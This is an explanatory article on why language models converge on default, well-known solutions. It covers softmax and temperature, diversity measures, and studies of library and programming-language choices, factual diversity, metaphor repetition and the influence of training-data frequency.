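# Why language models favour well-known solutions, and how sampling and prompting affect it

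## How does a language model settle on one answer when several would do?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one small unit at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. People ask these models to write code, solve problems, make plans and draft prose, and many of these requests have more than one good answer. Many algorithms can sort a list, several timetables can meet the same constraints, and a short story can begin almost anywhere. Yet a model given the same request many times tends to return the same answer, usually a familiar one. Researchers call this tendency mode collapse, diversity collapse or homogenisation.

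Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, give a small example. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to name a random city in the world, and the great majority of the replies named Valparaíso, Chile. Thousands of other cities would have been just as correct. Valparaíso is here the *default solution*: the valid solution that a model returns most often for a given prompt. The other cities make up the *long tail*, the many valid solutions that each have a small probability. (Valparaíso is hardly the most famous city on earth, so a default need not be the best-known candidate, though it often is.)

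### From scores to text

The unit of text is a *token*, a word or part of a word. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, it computes one raw score, a *logit*, for every token in that vocabulary. Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a formula called the *softmax* turns them into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u)}$$

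where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. Only differences between logits matter: a token whose logit is one point above another's is about 2.7 times as probable, whatever the two scores are.

At each step, the network outputs a whole list of probabilities, one for each possible next token. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, warns against the common phrase "predict the next best word" for that reason. The software that runs the model picks a token in a separate operation, which it can do in different ways. It then adds the token to the text, and the model computes a new list for the next position.

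The probability of a whole text therefore follows from a product rule. For a prompt $x$ and a reply made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a few early tokens, such as "First, sort the list", can commit the reply to one approach.

There are two basic ways to pick the token. *Greedy decoding* takes the most probable one, so the same prompt always leads to the same reply. *Sampling* draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into a piece for each token that is as long as the token's probability. A token with a probability of 45% may have the longest piece, but the dart lands elsewhere 55% of the time.

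The longer the text, the less likely sampling is to produce the same output as greedy decoding. Suppose the top token has probability 45% at each of seven steps. Greedy decoding picks all seven top tokens on every run. Sampling produces that sequence with probability 0.45 to the seventh power, or about one time in 270. The most probable outcome of a distribution is called its *mode*, and a long random sample almost never matches it.

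Greedy decoding does not reliably find the most probable complete text. For example, one opening might have probability 60% and lead to ten equally likely continuations, while another has probability 40% and leads to only one. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and ends with a text of probability 6%, although the text that starts with the other opening has probability 40%.

### Temperature

Most systems that sample also have a setting called *temperature*, written $T$, which divides the logits before the softmax:

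$$p_T(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)} \;\propto\; p(v)^{1/T}.$$

The right-hand form, which is easier to work with, raises each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5% to three approaches to a problem. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so the values become 0.49, 0.0625 and 0.0025 before rescaling. At temperature 2 the power is one half, so the formula takes square roots instead.

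| Temperature | Approach A | Approach B | Approach C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 2 | 54% | 32% | 14% |

Low temperatures sharpen the distribution, and as $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. High temperatures flatten it towards an equal chance for every token in the vocabulary, including tokens that make no sense in context. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the candidates, so Approach A remains the most likely, but its lead shrinks as the temperature rises.

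The example treats each approach as a single choice, but a real approach unfolds over many tokens and may have several possible openings. Temperature can therefore change which solution is most likely, even though it cannot change the ranking of individual tokens. Suppose approach A has one opening with probability 40%, while approach B has three openings with 20% each. At temperature 1, B is the default, with 60% of the replies. At temperature 0.5, the squaring reduces the smaller probabilities proportionally more, so A moves ahead with 57%, and greedy decoding returns A every time.

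### Where the concentration can come from

Greedy decoding repeats answers because it always picks the likeliest next token. Sampling at temperature 1, which Aboulalaâ calls ancestral or pure sampling, does not favour the likeliest option beyond its probability, so repeated answers there need another explanation. At this temperature the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged, and drawing one token after another produces each complete text with exactly the probability that the product rule assigns to it. A model that gave three approaches a probability of one third each would return each of them about 100 times in 300 samples.

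If 270 of 300 samples use the same approach, and the sampling settings don't alter the model's distribution, then the model gave that approach a probability of roughly 90%. In general, such concentration must come from the distribution, from settings that sharpen it (a temperature below 1, or *cutoff sampling*, which keeps only the top-ranked next tokens), or from both.

Experiments with the sharpening switched off indicate that the distribution alone can do a great deal. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave language models logic puzzles with a known list of correct answers and told them that any correct answer would do. One of the models, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, ran at temperature 1 with no cutoff. It still concentrated on a default well beyond chance, as did the others. Across the models, the default took 58% to 72% of the valid answers on puzzles with six solutions.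 Even choice among the six would have put the most frequent answer at about 26%. (The figure is above one sixth because in 32 draws some answer always comes out ahead by luck.)

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had models play rock-paper-scissors, also sampling at temperature 1 from the full distribution. A good player should give each move a probability of one third. The untuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 tended to put about half their probability on a single move, and one tuned version put nearly all of its probability on one move in some rounds.

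Outside the laboratory, the two causes are harder to separate. According to Aboulalaâ, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use a default temperature of 1.0 when programmers call their models directly, while DeepSeek reports 0.6 for its web interface. The first three companies do not disclose the temperatures used in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and several leading models now reject any setting but the default. Someone who gets the same answer ten times in a chat window therefore cannot tell how much the settings contributed to the repetition.

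Ten tries are also too few to show that the model can no longer produce the alternatives. A solution with a probability of 5% will be absent from ten independent tries about 60% of the time.

### One solution, many wordings

The product rule assigns probabilities to exact strings of text, but people who want a different answer usually want a different idea. The probability of a *solution* is the sum over all the texts that express it:

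$$P(s \mid x) = \sum_{y \text{ expresses } s} p(y \mid x).$$

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how different names for the same answer compete for probability in multiple-choice tests. "Computer" and "PC" can name the same thing, but because probability is finite, each string takes some away from the other. A wrong option with a single common name can then outscore a right one with several. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) likewise treats "whirlpool bath", "bath" and "bathtub" as one class of strings whose probabilities should be added together. West and Potts calculate the probability of the move "rock" by combining the probabilities of all the tokens that stand for it.

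In long replies, an idea is far more probable than any one wording of it. If a thousand wordings of the same idea each have a probability of 0.09%, the idea has a probability of 90%. No two samples might match word for word, so a reader who compared only the wording would think the model highly inventive. For example, two programs can differ in every variable name and comment and still use the same algorithm.

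*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures variety of wording and variety of meaning separately. In replies to creative-writing prompts, a tuned model scored 0.80 for varied wording, compared with 0.23 for the model it came from, but its score for varied meaning was lower, at 0.20 compared with 0.54.

Measuring how repetitive a model is also requires deciding what counts as a different solution. This is easy in Hou and Tang's puzzles, because it is clear whether two answers make the same assignments. In fiction or software design, it takes judgement. For example, a detective story set in Oslo and one set in Lima could count as one idea or two. The same model will look more repetitive if its answers are sorted into broad groups than if they are sorted into narrow ones.

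### How training produces the distribution

Developers build a modern model in stages, and each stage can shift probability from one solution to another. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers released the data and the intermediate models along with the finished ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages.

Developers first produce a *base model* through *pretraining*, in which they adjust the model's parameters so that it gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next in a huge collection of text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. As Aboulalaâ explains, this objective severely penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something that does occur, so a base model has to spread its probability widely. But an approach that appears in thousands of tutorials should still receive more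 probability than one that appears in a single old paper.

*Post-training* is all the training that follows pretraining on general text. It usually begins with *fine-tuning on demonstrations*, also called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text now consists of prompts paired with good replies written by people or other models. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think learned at this stage from about 2.3 million worked examples produced by two other models.

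*Preference tuning* uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, where a person or a judge model has chosen one reply over the other. Training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Olmo 3 uses a common method called direct preference optimization (DPO).

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program checks the model's own attempts, for instance by comparing a number with the correct answer or running tests, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. If the program checks only correctness, it gives a correct but unusual solution the same reward as a textbook one.

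Some models, such as Olmo 3 Think, also write *reasoning tokens*, text in which they work through a problem before the final answer. The related Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Models score and draw reasoning tokens in the same way as any other tokens, so a model may settle on an approach well before its final answer begins.

Post-training generally sharpens the distribution, but sometimes the base model already has the preference. When West and Potts asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7. The base models chose far more evenly, but 7 was still their most common answer.

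### Measuring the concentration

The simplest measure is the *share of the default solution*, the percentage of valid answers that give the most common solution. The baseline for comparison is the share expected if all solutions were equally likely, which is slightly higher than an even split. With two equally likely solutions and 32 answers, the more frequent solution averages about 57% because one usually gets ahead by chance.

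The share of the default ignores how the remaining answers divide up. For that, researchers borrow the *effective number* from ecology, where it counts species. As *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains, an effective number of *h* means that a collection is as diverse as one with *h* equally common species. Hou and Tang compute it from the shares $q_s$ of the solutions as

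$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_s q_s^2}.$$

For the three approaches at 70%, 25% and 5%, the squares of the probabilities add up to 0.555, so the effective number of approaches is 1/0.555, or about 1.8. This is slightly less varied than an even split between two approaches. The effective number falls to about 1.3 at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 2.4 at temperature 2.

Other researchers use the exponential of the entropy, $\exp(-\sum_s q_s \ln q_s)$, which gives more weight to rare solutions and comes to 2.1 for the same 70–25–5 mix. Both versions equal exactly 2 for an even split between two solutions. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which applies the entropy version to factual claims, notes that a model with double the value is effectively twice as diverse, and the same is true of the other version. But figures from the two formulas are not comparable with each other.

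The effective number can mislead on its own. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, but the effective number of comparisons was 6.23 because 132 responses gave several metaphors instead of one. Among the 617 that gave a single metaphor, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number was only 1.86.

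A different measure, *pass@k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* samples is correct. If each independent sample has a 10% chance of solving a problem, then 16 samples have a $1 - 0.9^{16}$, or about 81%, chance of including a correct one. Variety raises pass@k only by making it more likely that at least one sample is correct, so 16 copies of one correct program score the same as 16 different correct programs.

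Where nobody can list the solutions, researchers often use *embedding similarity*. A separate model turns each reply into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how alike the replies are. One minus the average cosine over all pairs gives a diversity score. The method takes little computation and works on any text, but its numbers are hard to interpret. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of replies that answered the same prompt with different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8, while replies to unrelated prompts typically had a similarity of around 0.11. Much of the similarity between two answers can therefore come from answering the same question.

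These measures mean little without *validity*, the share of outputs that are correct or acceptable. Nonsense is very diverse, so Banayeeanzade and colleagues define diversity only over valid outputs and report validity separately. If only one in ten of a model's answers is valid, but those are spread evenly over six solutions, the model scores an effective number of 6 and is still close to useless. High temperatures can lower validity because the vocabulary holds so many unsuitable tokens. If these have a combined probability of 3% at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

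When diversity falls, it also matters whether the lost outputs were valid, because a model that stops making mistakes will produce less varied output without losing anything useful. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from a real narrowing among correct answers by measuring diversity twice, once over all outputs and once over only the correct ones. On IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable requirements, 83% of the diversity that disappeared in post-training was also missing among the correct outputs. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the figure was under 10%, so nearly all the lost variety consisted of wrong answers.

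## How strongly do models favour well-known solutions?

### Libraries and programming languages

Defaults are easy to measure in code, because a program shows which tools its writer picked. Most programs import *libraries*, packages of ready-made code, and several libraries usually exist for the same job. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) tested what eight models pick when the request leaves the choice open. The models, all old by now, were OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, and four open models.

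In one experiment, eight models each wrote three answers to each of 525 Python tasks. The prompt told them to use an external library but didn't name one. All eight relied most on NumPy for numerical work, pandas for tables of data and Matplotlib for charts. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks, which Twist and colleagues contrast with the more than 7,000 Python libraries that had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025. That comparison exaggerates how narrow the models' choices are, since the benchmark's reference solutions use just 34 libraries. The models' use of NumPy is better evidence that they favour well-known libraries, because they used it in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions don't.

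Twist and colleagues also asked each model 100 times for the opening code of each of five larger projects. For a database project, every model used the library SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its responses. For a web scraper, a program that collects data from websites, all 800 responses used the libraries Beautiful Soup and Requests. On other projects, the models had different defaults. For deep learning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always used PyTorch, while five of the other models used TensorFlow in 85% to 100% of their responses.

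Some of this repetition comes from the sampling settings. The researchers ran every model at its provider's default temperature, which was 0.6 to 0.7 for the open models and 1.0 for the others. The open models were more repetitive.

It is harder to say whether the models neglect *better* libraries. Twist and colleagues looked for alternatives that were quickly gaining popularity but that the models rarely used. Polars, for example, does much the same work as pandas and was gaining stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub twice as fast. The models used pandas in 58% of the computation tasks and Polars in none. But the researchers call stars an imperfect measure and suggest adding downloads, the number of projects that depend on a library, and the pace of its development. Even those would measure popularity, and a popular library can still be the wrong choice for a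 particular task. An older one often has better documentation and behaves more predictably.

The results for programming languages come closer to showing that models default to a poor choice. The models used Python for 90% to 97% of ordinary benchmark tasks that named no language. The researchers then described five projects for which Python is usually a poor choice because it runs slowly and handles parallel work badly. These included a trading platform that must react with very little delay and a library for running tasks in parallel. Python was still the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58% of combinations, not of responses). Seven of the eight models wrote the trading platform mostly in Python. No model used Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors, for any of the five projects.

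Twist and colleagues counted which languages the models used but did not compare the programs' performance, so the case against Python rests on general engineering knowledge and the models' own recommendations. When asked to rank the best languages for the same projects, the models did not place Python highly and sometimes left it out. In 33 of the 40 cases, the language a model used most was not the one it ranked first.

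Newer evidence suggests that the narrowness depends on the setting. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 changes that coding agents had proposed to real software projects, and found that the agents used a "surprisingly diverse" set of libraries. However, only 1.3% of the changes added a new library to the project. An agent working in an existing codebase mostly uses libraries that the project's developers have already chosen, so much of the variety may reflect the developers' choices rather than the agent's.

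### Human solutions to the same problems

None of these figures shows how varied human programmers would be. An earlier study did make that comparison. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, proposed the term *generative monoculture* for output that is narrower than the human-written material a model probably learned from. They define it as

$$\text{Dispersion}\big(h(x) \mid x \sim P_{\text{gen}}\big) < \text{Dispersion}\big(h(x) \mid x \sim P_{\text{src}}\big)$$

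where $P_{\text{src}}$ is the distribution of human texts, $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the distribution of the model's texts, and $h$ extracts the feature of interest, such as the algorithm a program uses. Dispersion can be any measure of spread, for example entropy. The result therefore depends on which feature the researchers choose.

For code, Wu and colleagues took 100 easy problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. For each problem, they compared 20 correct human solutions with at least 20 correct ones from GPT-4 or Claude 3 Sonnet. Another model listed the algorithms in each program, and the researchers measured the overlap between pairs of lists with the *Jaccard index*, the number of algorithms two lists share divided by the number of distinct algorithms across both. For example, a program that uses sorting and binary search and one that uses only sorting score 1/2. On most problems,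 the models' solutions overlapped heavily, and more than the human ones did. Plagiarism-detection software gave the human solutions a score of zero on every problem and the models' solutions very high scores. On DivAlgo, a benchmark of algorithmic variety, the most varied model reached about a third of human diversity.

Wu and colleagues also found that the models' solutions were more than twice as accurate as the average human submission, ran faster and used less memory. In this case the models had narrowed towards good code. But the comparison is between averages, so it doesn't show whether any of the human algorithms that the models never used would have beaten the models' default.

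The study also covered book reviews, where the narrowing brings no such advantage. The researchers collected ten human reviews of each of 742 books and had models write their own. A classifier scored how positive each review was, from zero to one, and the researchers averaged the scores for each book. Human reviews averaged above 0.95 for only 2.8% of books, compared with 82.1% for reviews by Llama-2-chat, a tuned model from Meta, and 100% for those by GPT-4. The base model behind Llama-2-chat was close to the human figure, at 5.9%. Asking for a review in the voice of a particular person lowered Llama-2-chat's figure to 58.1%, still far above the human one.

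### When programmers use a model

People can reject a model's suggestions or steer it elsewhere, so a model with a strong default does not necessarily make its users' work more alike. Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, tested this with 20 student programmers. Each solved two tasks with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on GPT-4.1, and two without outside help. In each pair, one task required an algorithm that met explicit limits on time or memory, and the other required designing an application or feature, such as a calendar that handles scheduling conflicts.

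The researchers converted the 80 solutions into embeddings and compared answers to the same question, excluding wrong ones. With the assistant, the average distance between algorithmic solutions fell by 44.9%. In a permutation test, which shuffles the labels "assisted" and "unassisted" many times, chance alone produced such a gap with a probability of 0.005. For system design, the average distance rose by 15.0%, but chance could easily produce a change of that size, and the distance rose for some of the four design questions and fell for others. Saghi and colleagues suggest that algorithmic problems have fewer reasonable approaches, so the model tends to suggest a few standard ones.

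The experiment doesn't establish that the assisted programmers came up with fewer algorithms. Two researchers read the solutions and counted nine distinct ideas without the assistant and six with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. For system design, the counts were 11 and 13. The average distance can fall even if the number of ideas stays similar, because more people may choose the same one. The distance may also reflect the form of the answers as well as their algorithms. All the assisted answers were code, while 7 of the 40 unassisted ones were pseudocode or plain descriptions. But if form explained the whole effect, the system designs should have become more alike too. The experiment is also small, and only two of its four algorithmic questions had enough valid answers under both conditions to compare.

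However, two raters judged 32 of the 40 assisted solutions fully correct, compared with 18 of the 40 unassisted ones. The unassisted group had no access to web search or documentation, which programmers normally have, so the experiment probably overstates the benefit of a model in ordinary work. It may also overstate the loss of variety, because people who search the web for a standard problem find standard answers too.

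### Factual claims

Researchers can compare models' answers to factual questions with information on the web. *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led from the University of Copenhagen, tested 27 models on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. It used 200 differently worded requests for each topic, such as a request for an essay, and collected 1.7 million responses.

Counting the distinct claims in the responses was difficult. The researchers used a model to split each response into separate statements, 70 million in all, and then a smaller language model to check whether pairs of similar statements implied each other. Statements that did, such as "The wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the wall came down", counted as one claim. The researchers then used the entropy formula to calculate the effective number of claims for each topic.

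They also had to correct for rare claims. A source with many rare claims needs a larger sample to reveal them, so samples of equal size would make varied sources look more uniform than they are. The researchers estimated how completely each sample covered its source, then trimmed the samples until all were about equally complete.

The researchers compared the models with a deliberately modest baseline of up to 40 pages that Google returned for the name of the topic. These pages reached an average effective number of 3,110 claims per topic, while the most varied model, OpenAI's GPT-5, reached 2,621. The web pages were therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, and GPT-5 was about 16% less varied than the web pages. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the University of Copenhagen's press announcement of the study, incorrectly describes the model as 18.7% less varied. The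 true gap is probably larger than either figure, because the web samples often covered less of their source than the models' samples did, and the researchers could not correct for the difference.

GPT-5's answers were also far more varied than the typical model's. In a statistical model of all the results, a system answering from memory had an effective number of about 940, less than a third of the figure for web search. Giving the systems passages from web pages raised it to about 1,600. Smaller models tended to give more varied answers than larger ones. Variety increased over about three years in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest single jumps in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3.

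Forty web pages usually have many different authors, while each model is a single source however the researchers phrase the question. This gave the web pages an advantage that has little to do with how models work. The result therefore matters most for what people read collectively if they all stop searching and ask the same model. An individual might still learn more from a model's one long answer than from the first link in a search.

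The researchers did not score the claims for truth or relevance, and they note that variety should be weighed against both. Some of the web's extra claims are surely mistakes or trivia, but a further test indicates that the models also leave out useful knowledge. For topics tied to eight countries, the researchers matched the models' claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of the countries, the claims reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and for none was the reverse true. All the prompts were in English, which may partly explain this.

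### Metaphors, stories and mottos

The best-known evidence about open-ended writing comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The Hechinger Report says the paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences. Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, picked 100 of them, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times at temperature 1 with cutoff sampling.

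They found that in 79% of cases, the 50 answers one model gave to one request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The Hechinger Report adds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked repeatedly for a short story about a colourful toad, kept naming the toad Ziggy or Pip.

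Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, far below 0.8. But answering the same question raises the score by itself, so unrelated answers are too low a baseline.

Schaeffer and colleagues made the missing comparison using the original study's responses. They looked for pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another to a thief. To find these pairs, they grouped the answers by their embeddings for 50 requests, and for 15 requests they had a language model read each answer and name its main idea.

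| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated requests | 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by a model) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, all pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* | not given | 61% |

The figure in the last row comes from a run at temperature 2 with min-p, a cutoff rule meant to increase variety. It would be at least as high at ordinary settings.

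Even in this stricter comparison, the original study's pairs pass 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, which still implies a lot of repetition. If pairs with different ideas pass 0.8 in 32% of cases and pairs with the same idea always do, about 43% of all pairs must share an idea to bring the total to 61%. If pairs with different ideas pass in only 20% of cases, the share is about 52%. Some pairs with the same idea surely fall below 0.8, so the shares must be higher. The estimate is rough because the rows come from different sets of answers.

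The comparison may be a little too strict because Schaeffer and colleagues measured it on text written by models. Any style that models share within a topic would make different ideas look more alike and so reduce the excess.

Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 time metaphors from 43 of the models in the original study. The river was even more common among these than among their own 750 metaphors.

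| Time is compared to | 15 newer models | 43 models from the original study |
|---|---|---|
| a river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| a thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| a weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

(The columns can add up to more than 100% because some responses contain several metaphors.)

Jiang and colleagues described the answers as two clusters, a large one around the river and a smaller one around the weaver. The labels instead show one dominant metaphor and a long tail of others, among which the weaver does not stand out. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious than the text Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It describes two prominent regions in a two-dimensional plot of the data and says the unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

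The long tail of less common metaphors matters to anyone who wants a different answer, because changing the prompt or the settings would help little if the models could produce only two metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues did raise the measured variety by rewording the prompt. But the less common metaphors are rarer than the list suggests. Of the 37 comparisons in the newer responses, 26 appeared only where a model offered several metaphors at once, and 5 of the 15 models gave most of those responses. A user who gets one metaphor per request would rarely see those 26.

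Schaeffer and colleagues also tested eleven other subjects, including love, silence and the Internet, and the answers about time were among the least varied on most of their measures. Across all twelve subjects, the most common idea accounted for about 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. This is probably a fairer estimate of how strongly models concentrate on one metaphor than the 80.5% for time.

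### How varied are people?

"Time is a river" is one of the oldest metaphors; Schaeffer and colleagues trace it to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. *Artificial Hivemind* has no human answers to the same prompts, so its results don't show whether models use the metaphor more often than people do. If 80% of people would also write about a river, the models are imitating people accurately, but if only 20% would, the models have lost most of the variety in human writing.

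A model's repeated answers should be compared with those of many people who answer once each. One person asked for the same metaphor 50 times would get bored or start to repeat themselves, and we would learn little from either about the effect of models. A society could lose the variety among its members if they all begin to ask the same few systems.

Such data have become hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small trial with paid online participants but left out the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

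In studies that include human answers, people's answers are generally more varied than models'. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compared people's and models' ratings of emotions on a six-point scale. People spread their ratings over more of the scale than the models did for every emotion and cultural group. Rating emotions is very different from solving a problem, but people and models were at least asked the same thing.

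Another option is to use a base model as the reference. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compare tuned models' proposals for dealing with climate change with those of their own base models, using identical prompts. They argue that this method understates the loss of variety relative to people, because a base model has already compressed what people wrote. However, it shows which proposals become more or less prominent after tuning, while an average similarity score shows only that something has changed.

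A human baseline would still not show whether the answers models leave out are any good. People might produce many more metaphors for time than models do, most of them worse than comparing it to a river. *Artificial Hivemind* has some evidence on quality, collected for another purpose. For each of 50 requests, 25 people rated each of 15 different model-written answers. Individual raters often disagreed, but different answers often received similar average ratings. So a request can have several answers that people like about equally, and a model that always returns one of them leaves out others that are just as good. Jiang and colleagues did not sort the answers by how rarely models produce them, so the ratings cannot show whether the rare ones tend to be better or worse than the default.

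## What decides which solution becomes the default?

The simplest explanation for a default is that it appeared most often in the training data, and this explains many everyday choices, such as which library to import. But models also keep giving the same answer to newly written logic puzzles, where no answer has had time to become popular. In those puzzles, the order in which the prompt lists the options strongly affects which answer the model gives. In programming tasks, a few words of context can change which algorithm it uses.

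### Frequency in the training data

Pretraining rewards a model for matching frequencies. Suppose that a share $f_s$ of the programs that follow a certain kind of request in the training text use approach $s$, and that the model gives this approach a probability of $p_s$. Training tries to reduce the average loss

$$L = -\sum_s f_s \ln p_s,$$

which is smallest when every $p_s$ equals $f_s$. If 80% of the programs use one library and 20% use another, a model that assigns 80% and 20% has a loss of 0.50. A model that assigns 95% and 5% has a loss of 0.64, because it pays heavily whenever the second library turns up.

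An approach doesn't need a majority to become the default. Suppose half of the training examples give one answer and the other half are split evenly among ten others. A model that matches these frequencies gives the first answer a probability of 50% and each of the others 5%. Sampling then returns the first answer half the time, and greedy decoding returns it every time if each answer is a single token.

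In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested the effect of frequency by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems with contradictory solutions. In one version, all the wrong solutions followed a single false rule. When right and wrong solutions were equally common, the models showed almost no preference for the right ones. When wrong solutions made up 60% of the data, the models assigned the wrong solution a higher probability in 72% of test pairs. This rose to 90% of pairs when wrong solutions made up 80% of the data. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

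Evidence from full-sized models is harder to get because most developers keep their training data private. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products appear in 7.4 trillion tokens of the open Olmo 3 training data. They then asked two Olmo models which of two names was more popular. The larger model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.795 with the counts, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This figure is somewhat inflated because they chose only the 200 most and 200 least mentioned names of each type. The correlation was 0.51 within the most mentioned group and 0.31 within the least mentioned. The models were also judging popularity, which is a different task from choosing an answer.

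The link between training data and output is closer in code. Library developers often mark old functions as *deprecated* to tell programmers to stop using them. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) found that models often complete code with deprecated functions, partly because their training code contains them. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) summarises that study's rate as 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. On DivAlgo, the benchmark of algorithmic variety, models' choices correlate with which approach is more popular among human programmers.

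Language models favour common text even when only one answer is correct. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on decoding a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. GPT-4 succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded sentence was probable English and 13% when it was improbable, although the procedure is the same for both. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, did much better on a similar cipher but still scored 92% on probable sentences and 47% on improbable ones.

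### Popularity and quality

Popular methods are often good, since people tend to abandon methods that fail. But next-token prediction trains a model to prefer a better method only to the extent that people write about it more. Krestnikov's models learned a false rule as readily as a true one, and favoured the false one when it was more common.

The most popular solution may also be outdated. Training text accumulates over many years, so a function that was the right choice for a decade can appear more often than its replacement long after developers have deprecated it. And the most common choice suits the most common situation, which may differ from the user's, as it did when models wrote the trading platform in Python.

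Sometimes a common coding practice was never good. C programs often calculate how much memory they need before requesting it, and if the calculation overflows, the program can reserve too little and become open to attack. *Broken by Default* (2026) finds that models consistently leave out the check that prevents this, and suggests that they learned the omission from C code on the internet, most of which lacks the check. Explicitly telling the models to guard against overflow had no measurable effect on these tasks.

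The study did not vary the training data, so its explanation remains a hypothesis. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Manar H. (2025) ran an experiment that can test this kind of hypothesis. They trained one model on a collection of Python functions and another on the same collection without the functions in which a scanner detected a vulnerability. They concluded that secure training data matters for the reliability of programming assistants, though they also want better models and evaluations.

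### Defaults that are not especially common

Often the default is not the most common option, and it makes up a larger share of the answers than it would if models simply reproduced frequencies. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) gave 105 models 96 short requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", and repeated each request eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and carrot 92% of the vegetables.

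Parikh compared the answers with how often each word appears in large collections of text. More frequent words tended to receive more answers, but the average correlation within a category was only 0.30. The most popular answer was the most frequent word in just 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato", for example, is about three times as common as "carrot" but accounted for only 4 of the 828 vegetables named. The top answer averaged 63% of the total, compared with the 12% expected if models had drawn from the same set of answers in proportion to word frequency.

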